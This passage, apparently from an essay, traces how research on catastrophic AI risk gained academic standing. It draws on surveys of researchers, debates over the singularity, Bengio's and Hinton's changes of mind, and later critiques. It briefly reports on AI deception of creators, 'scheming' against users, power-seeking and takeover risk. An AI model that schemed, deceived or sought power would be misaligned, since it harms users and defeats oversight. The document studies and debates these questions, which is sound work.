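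The readings made little difference, though they should have changed people's minds if ignorance was the main problem. But a short passage may not be enough to change anyone's mind, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. The response rate was also low, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply.

Seventy-seven per cent of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. That position is sensible, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want experts to look into it, and it is close to the AAAI panel's.

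One participant criticized a reading for forecasting from rapid improvements, comparing it to Kurzweil's books, which extend Moore's law until a chip has as many transistors as the brain has neurons. The comment seems to be about Aschenbrenner's text, which does extend trends in this way, so the criticism is fairer than the AI researcher's in the LessWrong story.

### "Keep it quiet"

AI researchers also had a financial reason to discourage talk of catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who had written about confining AIs for the Chalmers symposium, sorted 35 of sceptics' objections into six groups in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021). One objection, "Keep it Quiet", is that public discussion of the risk could cost AI its funding, bring in regulation and perhaps start another AI winter. Others match several of the rival explanations. "Too Far" is about remoteness, "AI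 Safety Can't be Done Today" is about having nothing to experiment on, and "AI Safety Researchers are Non-Coders" is about credentials.

He gives one example of researchers acting on this fear. After a paper pointed out that somebody might build a dangerous AI on purpose, some senior researchers contacted the people who wrote it because they were worried about how it might affect the future development and funding of AI. A junior researcher could easily have taken such a message as a warning, though Yampolskiy doesn't say anyone made a threat. He also lists, without discussing it, the objection that important AI researchers might get angry and retaliate. None of this depends on the Singularity, because any convincing warning about AI risk could threaten funding.

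None of the 35 objections is about Kurzweil or the name "Singularity". This is only limited evidence that Singularity predictions didn't put academics off, because Yampolskiy was collecting arguments, and few people would offer fear of ridicule as an argument. He also didn't count how often people made each objection, and he wasn't neutral. He compared scepticism about AI risk with denial of climate change, and Field reports that he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%.

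Conitzer reports that during the Phoenix conference, someone at another scientific meeting called for 10% of the AI research budget to go to studying AI's effects on society. Conitzer remarked that with funding already tight, this might not make AI researchers more sympathetic to the people raising concerns. Dietterich had told Open Philanthropy that funding agencies were less interested in safety than in making AI more capable, and that grants would probably attract academics to safety. A researcher might therefore have avoided the subject simply for lack of funding.

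If researchers were keeping quiet out of fear, they should have expressed more worry in anonymous surveys than in public. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the 1,321 who answered one question gave a median chance of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That is a lot of private worry for a field in which only 1.5% of papers at the main conferences that year were about safety. But someone who sees a 5% chance of disaster may still prefer to work on computer vision, so the gap doesn't prove that researchers were hiding their concerns.

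A survey of researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language, comes closer to a proper test because it also asked people to guess their colleagues' answers. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports that 58% thought AGI should be an important concern for their field, and that respondents guessed their colleagues were similarly divided. The forty nervous computer scientists in the earlier example would all have guessed far too low. So language researchers in 2022 don't seem to have been hiding a widespread interest in AGI from one another. They may have been twenty years earlier, when nobody ran such a survey. Being concerned about AGI also doesn't have to mean fearing it.

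### Robots and outsiders

In 2014, Russell said that for years the idea of advanced machines harming society had belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community whose members usually lacked strong technical credentials. Conitzer wrote that AI researchers were frustrated to see a picture from *The Terminator* with every other news story about AI. A new name would not have fixed this, just as it would not have fixed the Cambridge centre's headlines.

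The evidence on credentials is less clear. Russell's agreement that the problem was real impressed Karnofsky, who had been looking for that kind of supporter. Bostrom had an Oxford post and avoided the word "Singularity", but he was a philosopher, and after his talk in Phoenix some AI researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave him undeserved credibility. Shane Legg had a doctorate in AI, but colleagues still rolled their eyes at him, while David McAllester kept his colleagues' respect. Being an AI researcher doesn't seem to have been enough without seniority.

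### The best case for the sceptics

Whether or not there was a stigma, we have to look at the sceptics' arguments to find out whether they were right about AI. Physicists may be right about cold fusion even though the topic is stigmatised. Mitchell gave Open Philanthropy a polite and reasonable answer, but he will still have been wrong if AI causes a catastrophe before 2034.

Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes perhaps the best case against an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence. He doubts that they would then improve themselves very fast for long enough to leave us far behind, and thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He gives four more reasons for doubt:

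- Good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became about eighteen times less productive, so companies had to put in far more effort to keep Moore's law going.
- A single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If machines do nine tenths of a hundred-day project instantly but can't speed up the rest, it still takes ten days.
- Growth runs into physical limits, such as energy, money and the size of atoms.
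- Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad then turns to Bostrom's model, in which

rate of intelligence growth = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. Suppose the machine does the work itself, so the effort doubles whenever its intelligence doubles. If the difficulty stays the same, each doubling takes as long as the last, say twelve months. If the difficulty halves with each doubling, the next doublings take six months, three months and so on, and intelligence becomes infinite within two years. If the difficulty doubles each time, the next doublings take two years, then four, then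 eight, so there is no explosion.

Bostrom supported the version in which difficulty falls by supposing that machines doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and better software. Thorstad replies that effort rose, because keeping chips improving took far more research. Chalmers instead argued that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between producing a computer and producing little. Thorstad objects that this is one case from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available.

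Thorstad's arguments have held up better than the older view that machines were far from being able to improve machines. By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research, so part of Good's feedback loop already exists. But this doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one easier. The companies have also spent far more on chips and staff, which could produce fast progress even if ideas were getting harder to find. And if AI writes a program in minutes but researchers wait weeks for enough computing power to test it, Thorstad's bottleneck remains. Better evidence against him would be progress that kept speeding up while spending and computing power stayed the same.

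Thorstad's arguments are less reassuring about catastrophic risk. He reports that huge increases in computing power have led to only steady gains in chess ratings, but those gains were enough for programs to overtake every human player. He accepts that people can warn of catastrophe without predicting an intelligence explosion, but says that they then have more to prove. Slower progress would give people time to react and rival AI projects time to catch up. Less powerful machines might be unable to kill everyone or take permanent control. And if the danger is far off, today's safety research may be useless by then. This objection was much stronger in 2005, when nobody knew what kind of AI would work, than in 2026, when researchers can test their methods on systems that help to design their own successors.

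## When did the subject become respectable, and what suspicion remains?

Bart Selman co-chaired the AAAI panel that played down the danger from AI in 2009. In his slides for the Puerto Rico conference's session on the intelligence explosion in January 2015, he recalled that the panel had wanted careful study but saw no great urgency. Five years later, he wrote, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers". He credited this mainly to machine perception, which was starting to work after more than fifty years.

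Perception mattered because researchers had written reasoning and planning programs that relied on some other system to identify what was in front of the machine, and for decades no system could. Selman's example was Stanley, a self-driving car that drove around "blind" in 2005. Once machines could recognise what they saw and heard, researchers could draw on all that earlier work.

The speed of the change surprised even people who worked on vision. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, said that getting a machine to describe a picture would take another cycle of basic research, which he expected to last at least twenty years, according to *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom. A month later Google announced a program that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the program was only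 associating objects with words, but he allowed that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he had been wrong. Tom Mitchell, who had been on the AAAI panel, told Khatchadourian that twenty-five years earlier he had felt there were gaping holes in the field's knowledge, but that he no longer did.

Selman's explanation supports the view that AI risk had seemed too remote to bother with. He did not mention Kurzweil or any change of vocabulary, but he did mention Hans Moravec, one of the best-known Singularity forecasters, who had long argued that progress in AI depended on hardware. The main ideas behind neural networks dated from the 1980s, but the networks needed far more computing power and data to work well. Many AI researchers had given up on them in the meantime, so Moravec had been more accurate on this point than much of the profession.

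Selman had a reason to prefer this explanation, since it meant that he and his colleagues had responded to evidence rather than fashion. Khatchadourian, who had no such stake, also gave deep learning much of the credit, but he noticed that the people raising the alarm now included "credentialled" scientists such as Martin Rees, as well as former members of the Extropians, a 1990s transhumanist discussion group.

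### A textbook author goes public

Stuart Russell's credentials were even more relevant. He began warning about AI in public in 2013, on a panel at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. In April 2014, before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, he published an article with Stephen Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark. They argued that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it and its long-term effects on whether anyone can control it. If the main problem with the warning had been that it came from outsiders, Russell's warnings should have solved it.

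Russell did impress funders. But David Krueger knew deep learning researchers who, despite Russell's eminence, wrote him off as "GOFAI", or good old-fashioned AI, the tradition that relied on logic and hand-written rules. These researchers were at last having some success after years of neglect, and probably did not want to hear that success might be dangerous. Russell's background was a poor reason to ignore him, because his argument applies to any powerful machine that pursues a badly specified goal, whatever techniques it uses.

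Andrew Ng, another former member of the AAAI panel, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also thought that, because people were already putting huge resources into making AI more capable, a better comparison was moving the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

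Russell thought that many of his colleagues were in denial. He had heard AI researchers argue, for example, that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. A report from the One Hundred Year Study, which grew out of the AAAI panel, surprised him most. The report said that, unlike in the movies, no race of superhuman robots was on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI against what looked like an attack.

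He was guessing at their motives, and he read the sentence a little unkindly, since a race of robots is a more specific idea than superhuman AI. But the reference to movies supports part of his suspicion, because it shows that in 2016, as in 2009, leading AI researchers were still responding to Hollywood films when they wrote about the long-term future.

### Counting experts in 2016

That same year, Oren Etzioni, who had joked about Bostrom's talk in Phoenix, published an article in MIT Technology Review titled "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had surveyed AI researchers himself, but asked only when they expected superintelligence. Of the answers, 67.5% were "more than 25 years", which he described as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

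In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Russell had given that answer in the survey and was still worried. They wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that Etzioni could just as easily have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

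They preferred the survey by Müller and Bostrom, who had asked researchers about harm as well as dates. More than half of the respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is better evidence than Etzioni's, but it doesn't separate extinction from lesser harms, so someone who expected nothing worse than mass unemployment could have been in that majority.

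Etzioni had also quoted an anonymous AAAI Fellow, a title the society gives to distinguished members, who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. In his published response to Dafoe and Russell, Etzioni wrote that he should not have used the quotation and had apologised to Bostrom, who accepted. The Fellow's anonymity and Etzioni's apology suggest that open ridicule was becoming less acceptable, though the insult hardly encouraged junior researchers to take Bostrom's side.

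### Bengio changes his mind

In his Puerto Rico slides, Selman had listed common sense among the things researchers still didn't know how to give a machine. His example was a sentence in which a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam. People know at once that "it" is the table. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months anyone with a web browser could talk to a machine that handled many such sentences.

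Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and began warning about the technology he had helped to create. Yoshua Bengio, Krueger's former supervisor, changed his mind that winter and spring, and signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Both men then signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement went much further than the Puerto Rico letter, which they had also signed.

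That August, Bengio explained in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* why he had set the risk aside for so long. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from existing methods, in which case nobody could yet design safety measures for it. And he assumed society would enjoy many benefits from AI well before any danger arrived.

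When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 then seemed better at deliberate reasoning, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He had spent over two years working on his own way to close the remaining gap. He was now 90% confident that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

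In a talk at Cambridge, Hinton gave him a further reason to worry about what would come next. Hinton argued that a machine using the same principles as the human mind would automatically be superhuman, because computers can copy what they learn to one another. People convey about 39 bits a second when they speak, and computers can exchange information many orders of magnitude faster.

Bengio had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood the argument, but he kept "looking the other way", partly, he thinks, because people want to believe their work is good. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he took the arguments seriously only when he began to think about the future of his children and grandchild. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that his reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral", and that he compared his situation to finding out that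 you have been building a bomb.

Bengio's case does not fit Severin Field's suggestion that many sceptics haven't come across the ideas, since Bengio had read a book about them. It also gives little support to the Singularity explanation. Bengio blamed distance, the lack of anything to work on, and his own pride in his research. He did not mention Kurzweil or say that he had feared for his reputation.

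But Bengio was one of the most famous people in his field, so he had less reason than almost anyone to fear for his reputation. He may also have left out an influence he hadn't noticed. In the same essay he criticised people who ridicule others' views as science fiction, which he had come close to doing himself in Montreal. At the end he thanked several people for their help, including Krueger.

For younger researchers, the two men's change of mind probably mattered more than their reasons. A student in 2024 who wanted to work on catastrophic AI risk could cite two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, who had built the methods everyone else was using. ChatGPT had also impressed students, so it is impossible to tell how much the two men's change of mind contributed to that year's jump in safety papers.

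### What researchers say when asked

A few famous people can make a field's researchers seem more worried than they are. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed ordinary AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the results from 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2022, 738 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML took part. The following year Grace's team also invited authors from four more conferences and journals, and 2,778 people took part.

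The team told participants to assume that people will eventually build "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
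| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Year by which such machines have a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share who want society to give safety research a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Most of the increase in support for safety research came before ChatGPT's release, since the team finished the 2022 survey in early August. Support among researchers grew by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, although they did not come to think disaster more likely and expected human-level machines only one year sooner. They did become less hopeful of an extremely good outcome.

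This is evidence that remoteness isn't the whole explanation. Safety research may have become more acceptable in those years, or *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the workshops may have shown people what it would involve. But only 167 people answered this question in 2016 and 263 in 2022. The conferences had also grown a great deal, so some of the change may have come from new researchers rather than from people changing their minds.

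Grace's team also asked about the intelligence explosion without using the word "Singularity". Participants read a short argument that if AI did nearly all research, progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median answer was that the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. The AAAI panel's verdict in 2009 was far less favourable. However, participants gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession two years after reaching human level. Many seem to have found Good's feedback loop plausible without expecting it to produce a superintelligence quickly.

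Researchers did not all agree that this was urgent. In 2023, 54% said Russell's problem, that machines do exactly what you ask for and not what you want, was very important or among the most important in the field. But they generally did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. 55% said people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

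### How far to trust the numbers

Tom Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had expressed doubts in Phoenix about the intelligence explosion, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, and doubted that most participants were analyzing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face complained that Grace's team had left out the main AI ethics conferences.

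Grace defended her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit because extinction came up. Participants who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment as everyone else, 5%, so AI safety enthusiasts cannot have produced that figure.

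But this reply partly supports Dietterich's point, since people who had hardly considered the question gave the same number as those who had. The survey answers also varied illogically with the wording. In 2023, one group gave a median probability of 5% that AI advances would cause extinction or a similar disaster, while another gave 10% that people's inability to control AI would cause it. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely.

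Other surveys have found lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 researchers with a median of 2% for extremely bad outcomes. They also cite a 2022 study in which AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Although these figures don't measure the risk itself, they show that a substantial minority of AI researchers take the possibility seriously, which matters for the subject's standing.

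O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, came to a very different conclusion by asking an open question. In June and July 2024 they asked people who had posted AI papers online what one thing worried them most about AI. Of the 4,260 people in the final sample, 3,718 wrote an answer. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, fewer than were about hype (5.1%). Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

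The researchers put another 4% of answers under "alignment and control", and had separate categories for advanced AI and for human disempowerment. All of these together make up roughly 10% of answers, or a little less, because one answer could belong to several categories. That is a small minority, but about as large as the group who worried most about malicious use.

O'Donovan and colleagues thought Grace's approach treated researchers as if they could see the future. Grace replied that her survey had a 15% response rate and theirs only 4%. They reported 7.6%, which is right if you count everyone who started the questionnaire, but the analysis included about 4% of the 99,516 people they invited.

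The two sets of results are compatible, because someone can think there is a 5% chance that AI destroys humanity and still worry more about fraud or fake news, which are already happening. Grace's results suggest that many AI researchers would not ridicule a colleague who studied extinction, though O'Donovan's suggest that most would prefer the colleague to work on something else.

More recent surveys have also found considerable concern, but about a broader range of harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if society carried on as usual. However, the organisers counted a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, which is far less severe than extinction. Even with practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10%,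 including inequality, environmental harm and dangerous capabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey with a much higher threshold. The institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI is to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, alongside questions about cybercrime and democratic backsliding. In 2009, the AAAI panel's chairs had grouped a similar question with science fiction.

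Audiences who choose to hear about AI risk are far more worried than researchers, so their views are a poor guide to opinion in the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people at a Harvard event in March 2026 put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average before the speakers began.

### From the Singularity to effective altruism

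The critics of Grace's survey objected to her funders as well as her questions. AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other organisations that promote effective altruism, and some researchers suspected that this had influenced the wording. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that the movement's reputation was deteriorating. Grace replied that she could "probably denounce EA or something", but said she thought she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. Twelve years earlier, an academic might have dismissed the Singularity Institute because of its name. Grace's critics had read her questions, but they also judged her by her ties to effective altruism.

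In late 2025, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told the publication Transformer that academics' attitude was like the suspicion you feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The comparison is older than effective altruism, though its target has changed. Yudkowsky was complaining about talk of "geek religion" in 2007, and Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher, told Khatchadourian in 2015 that the debate was "really about religion".

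Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, have made the connection explicit with the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is among the most important things we can do). Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap in members and ideas, have roots in eugenics, and have driven both the race to build AGI and the warnings about it.

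They are right about much of the field's history. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and when Khatchadourian followed him to the Royal Society, Bostrom was wearing an ankle band with contact details for a company that would freeze his body after death. The Singularity Institute originally meant to build a superintelligence, and Peter Thiel funded both DeepMind and MIRI. But the argument about badly specified goals also has other origins, and people can find it worrying without wanting immortality. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the mathematician Norbert Wiener stated it clearly in 1960.

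*Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) makes a similar critique at greater length. Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, groups the Singularity, superintelligence and existential risk as "speculative AI", and notes that people call the Singularity "the rapture of the geeks". So he still associates existential risk with the Singularity, despite the change in vocabulary.

Some of Grba's objections are about substance. Bostrom's early definition of existential risk covered any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. A future in which people lived fairly and sustainably, but without much new technology, could therefore count as a catastrophe alongside nuclear war, though few people outside the movement would agree. Grba also argues that nobody can check predictions about superintelligence against past cases, because there have been none. He warns that proposed remedies can be dangerous,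 citing a paper in which Bostrom described a worldwide surveillance system that would make people wear cameras and microphones.

Other parts of Grba's case are weaker. He doubts that a program built to pursue a fixed goal would ever make domination its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom and Omohundro worry about a machine that seeks power as a means to its goal. He also discusses the crimes of two cryptocurrency entrepreneurs who supported effective altruism. Those crimes are a good reason to be careful about the movement's donors, but they have no bearing on whether people could control a superintelligence.

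### Priorities and influence

Many critics worry more about what the idea displaces than about where it came from. Van Erven called vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from more urgent problems. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports a similar complaint from the journalist Alex Reisner, who noticed that Bengio warned in a talk of AIs deceiving their creators in the future but did not mention the fake videos already affecting public debate. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked in a keynote whether researchers were having "the wrong nightmares".

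This is a fair question about how to divide money and attention, and showing that extinction is possible doesn't answer it. But the critics rarely measure how much attention extinction has taken from other subjects. It seems to have taken little among the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed, since nearly all of them named something else as their main worry.

The concern about influence has better support. Besides relying on the same few donors, many AI safety researchers live near one another, work together and date one another, according to Transformer. One group of critics compared research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its users, to 1970s studies of ape language, whose researchers badly wanted to find language in apes and read too much into what the animals did. The critics take the risk of scheming seriously and ask for more careful experiments. Because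 the field depends on a few like-minded funders, it needs that sort of criticism, whatever its reputation.

Huw Price replies to people who dismiss the whole subject as too speculative that a grave enough danger deserves study even if its probability is low. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of killing everyone amounts, with eight billion people alive, to about 30 million deaths on average. Governments and universities study many smaller dangers, and nobody considers those researchers cranks.

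Grba would answer that such calculations are hard to apply when people have so little basis for estimating the probability. If inventing a tiny chance of an enormous loss were enough to justify a project, almost any imagined disaster would justify one. Price's argument therefore needs an independent reason to think the chance isn't negligible, such as a plausible account of how the disaster could happen. The argument also supports studying the risk, but doesn't establish that extinction risk should get most of the money for AI safety or determine what governments do. Many of the critics could accept it and keep their other objections.

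### Students and governments

The remaining suspicion has not kept students away. Saphra told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic" and that academia was "not hurting for students". In a 2024 paper, Saphra and a colleague joked about why academics were taking up one popular kind of safety research: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, received about twenty times as many applications in 2025 as three years earlier, and was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

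Applicants to MATS may not share its funders' beliefs, and some surely want a job at an AI company. But students who fear that studying AI safety will hurt their careers do not usually compete for a place on a programme that will put it on their CVs. People seem to be more suspicious of membership of a particular community than of the research.

Senior researchers can also disagree publicly about the danger and stay on good terms. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio called Yann LeCun a friend and wrote that they had debated many times but still held very different views.

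Politicians have adopted the vocabulary too, though they don't always share the worry. In September 2026, Axios reported, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence". On 14 September, according to the Associated Press, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Less than three weeks later, he announced a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force, the Washington Examiner reported.
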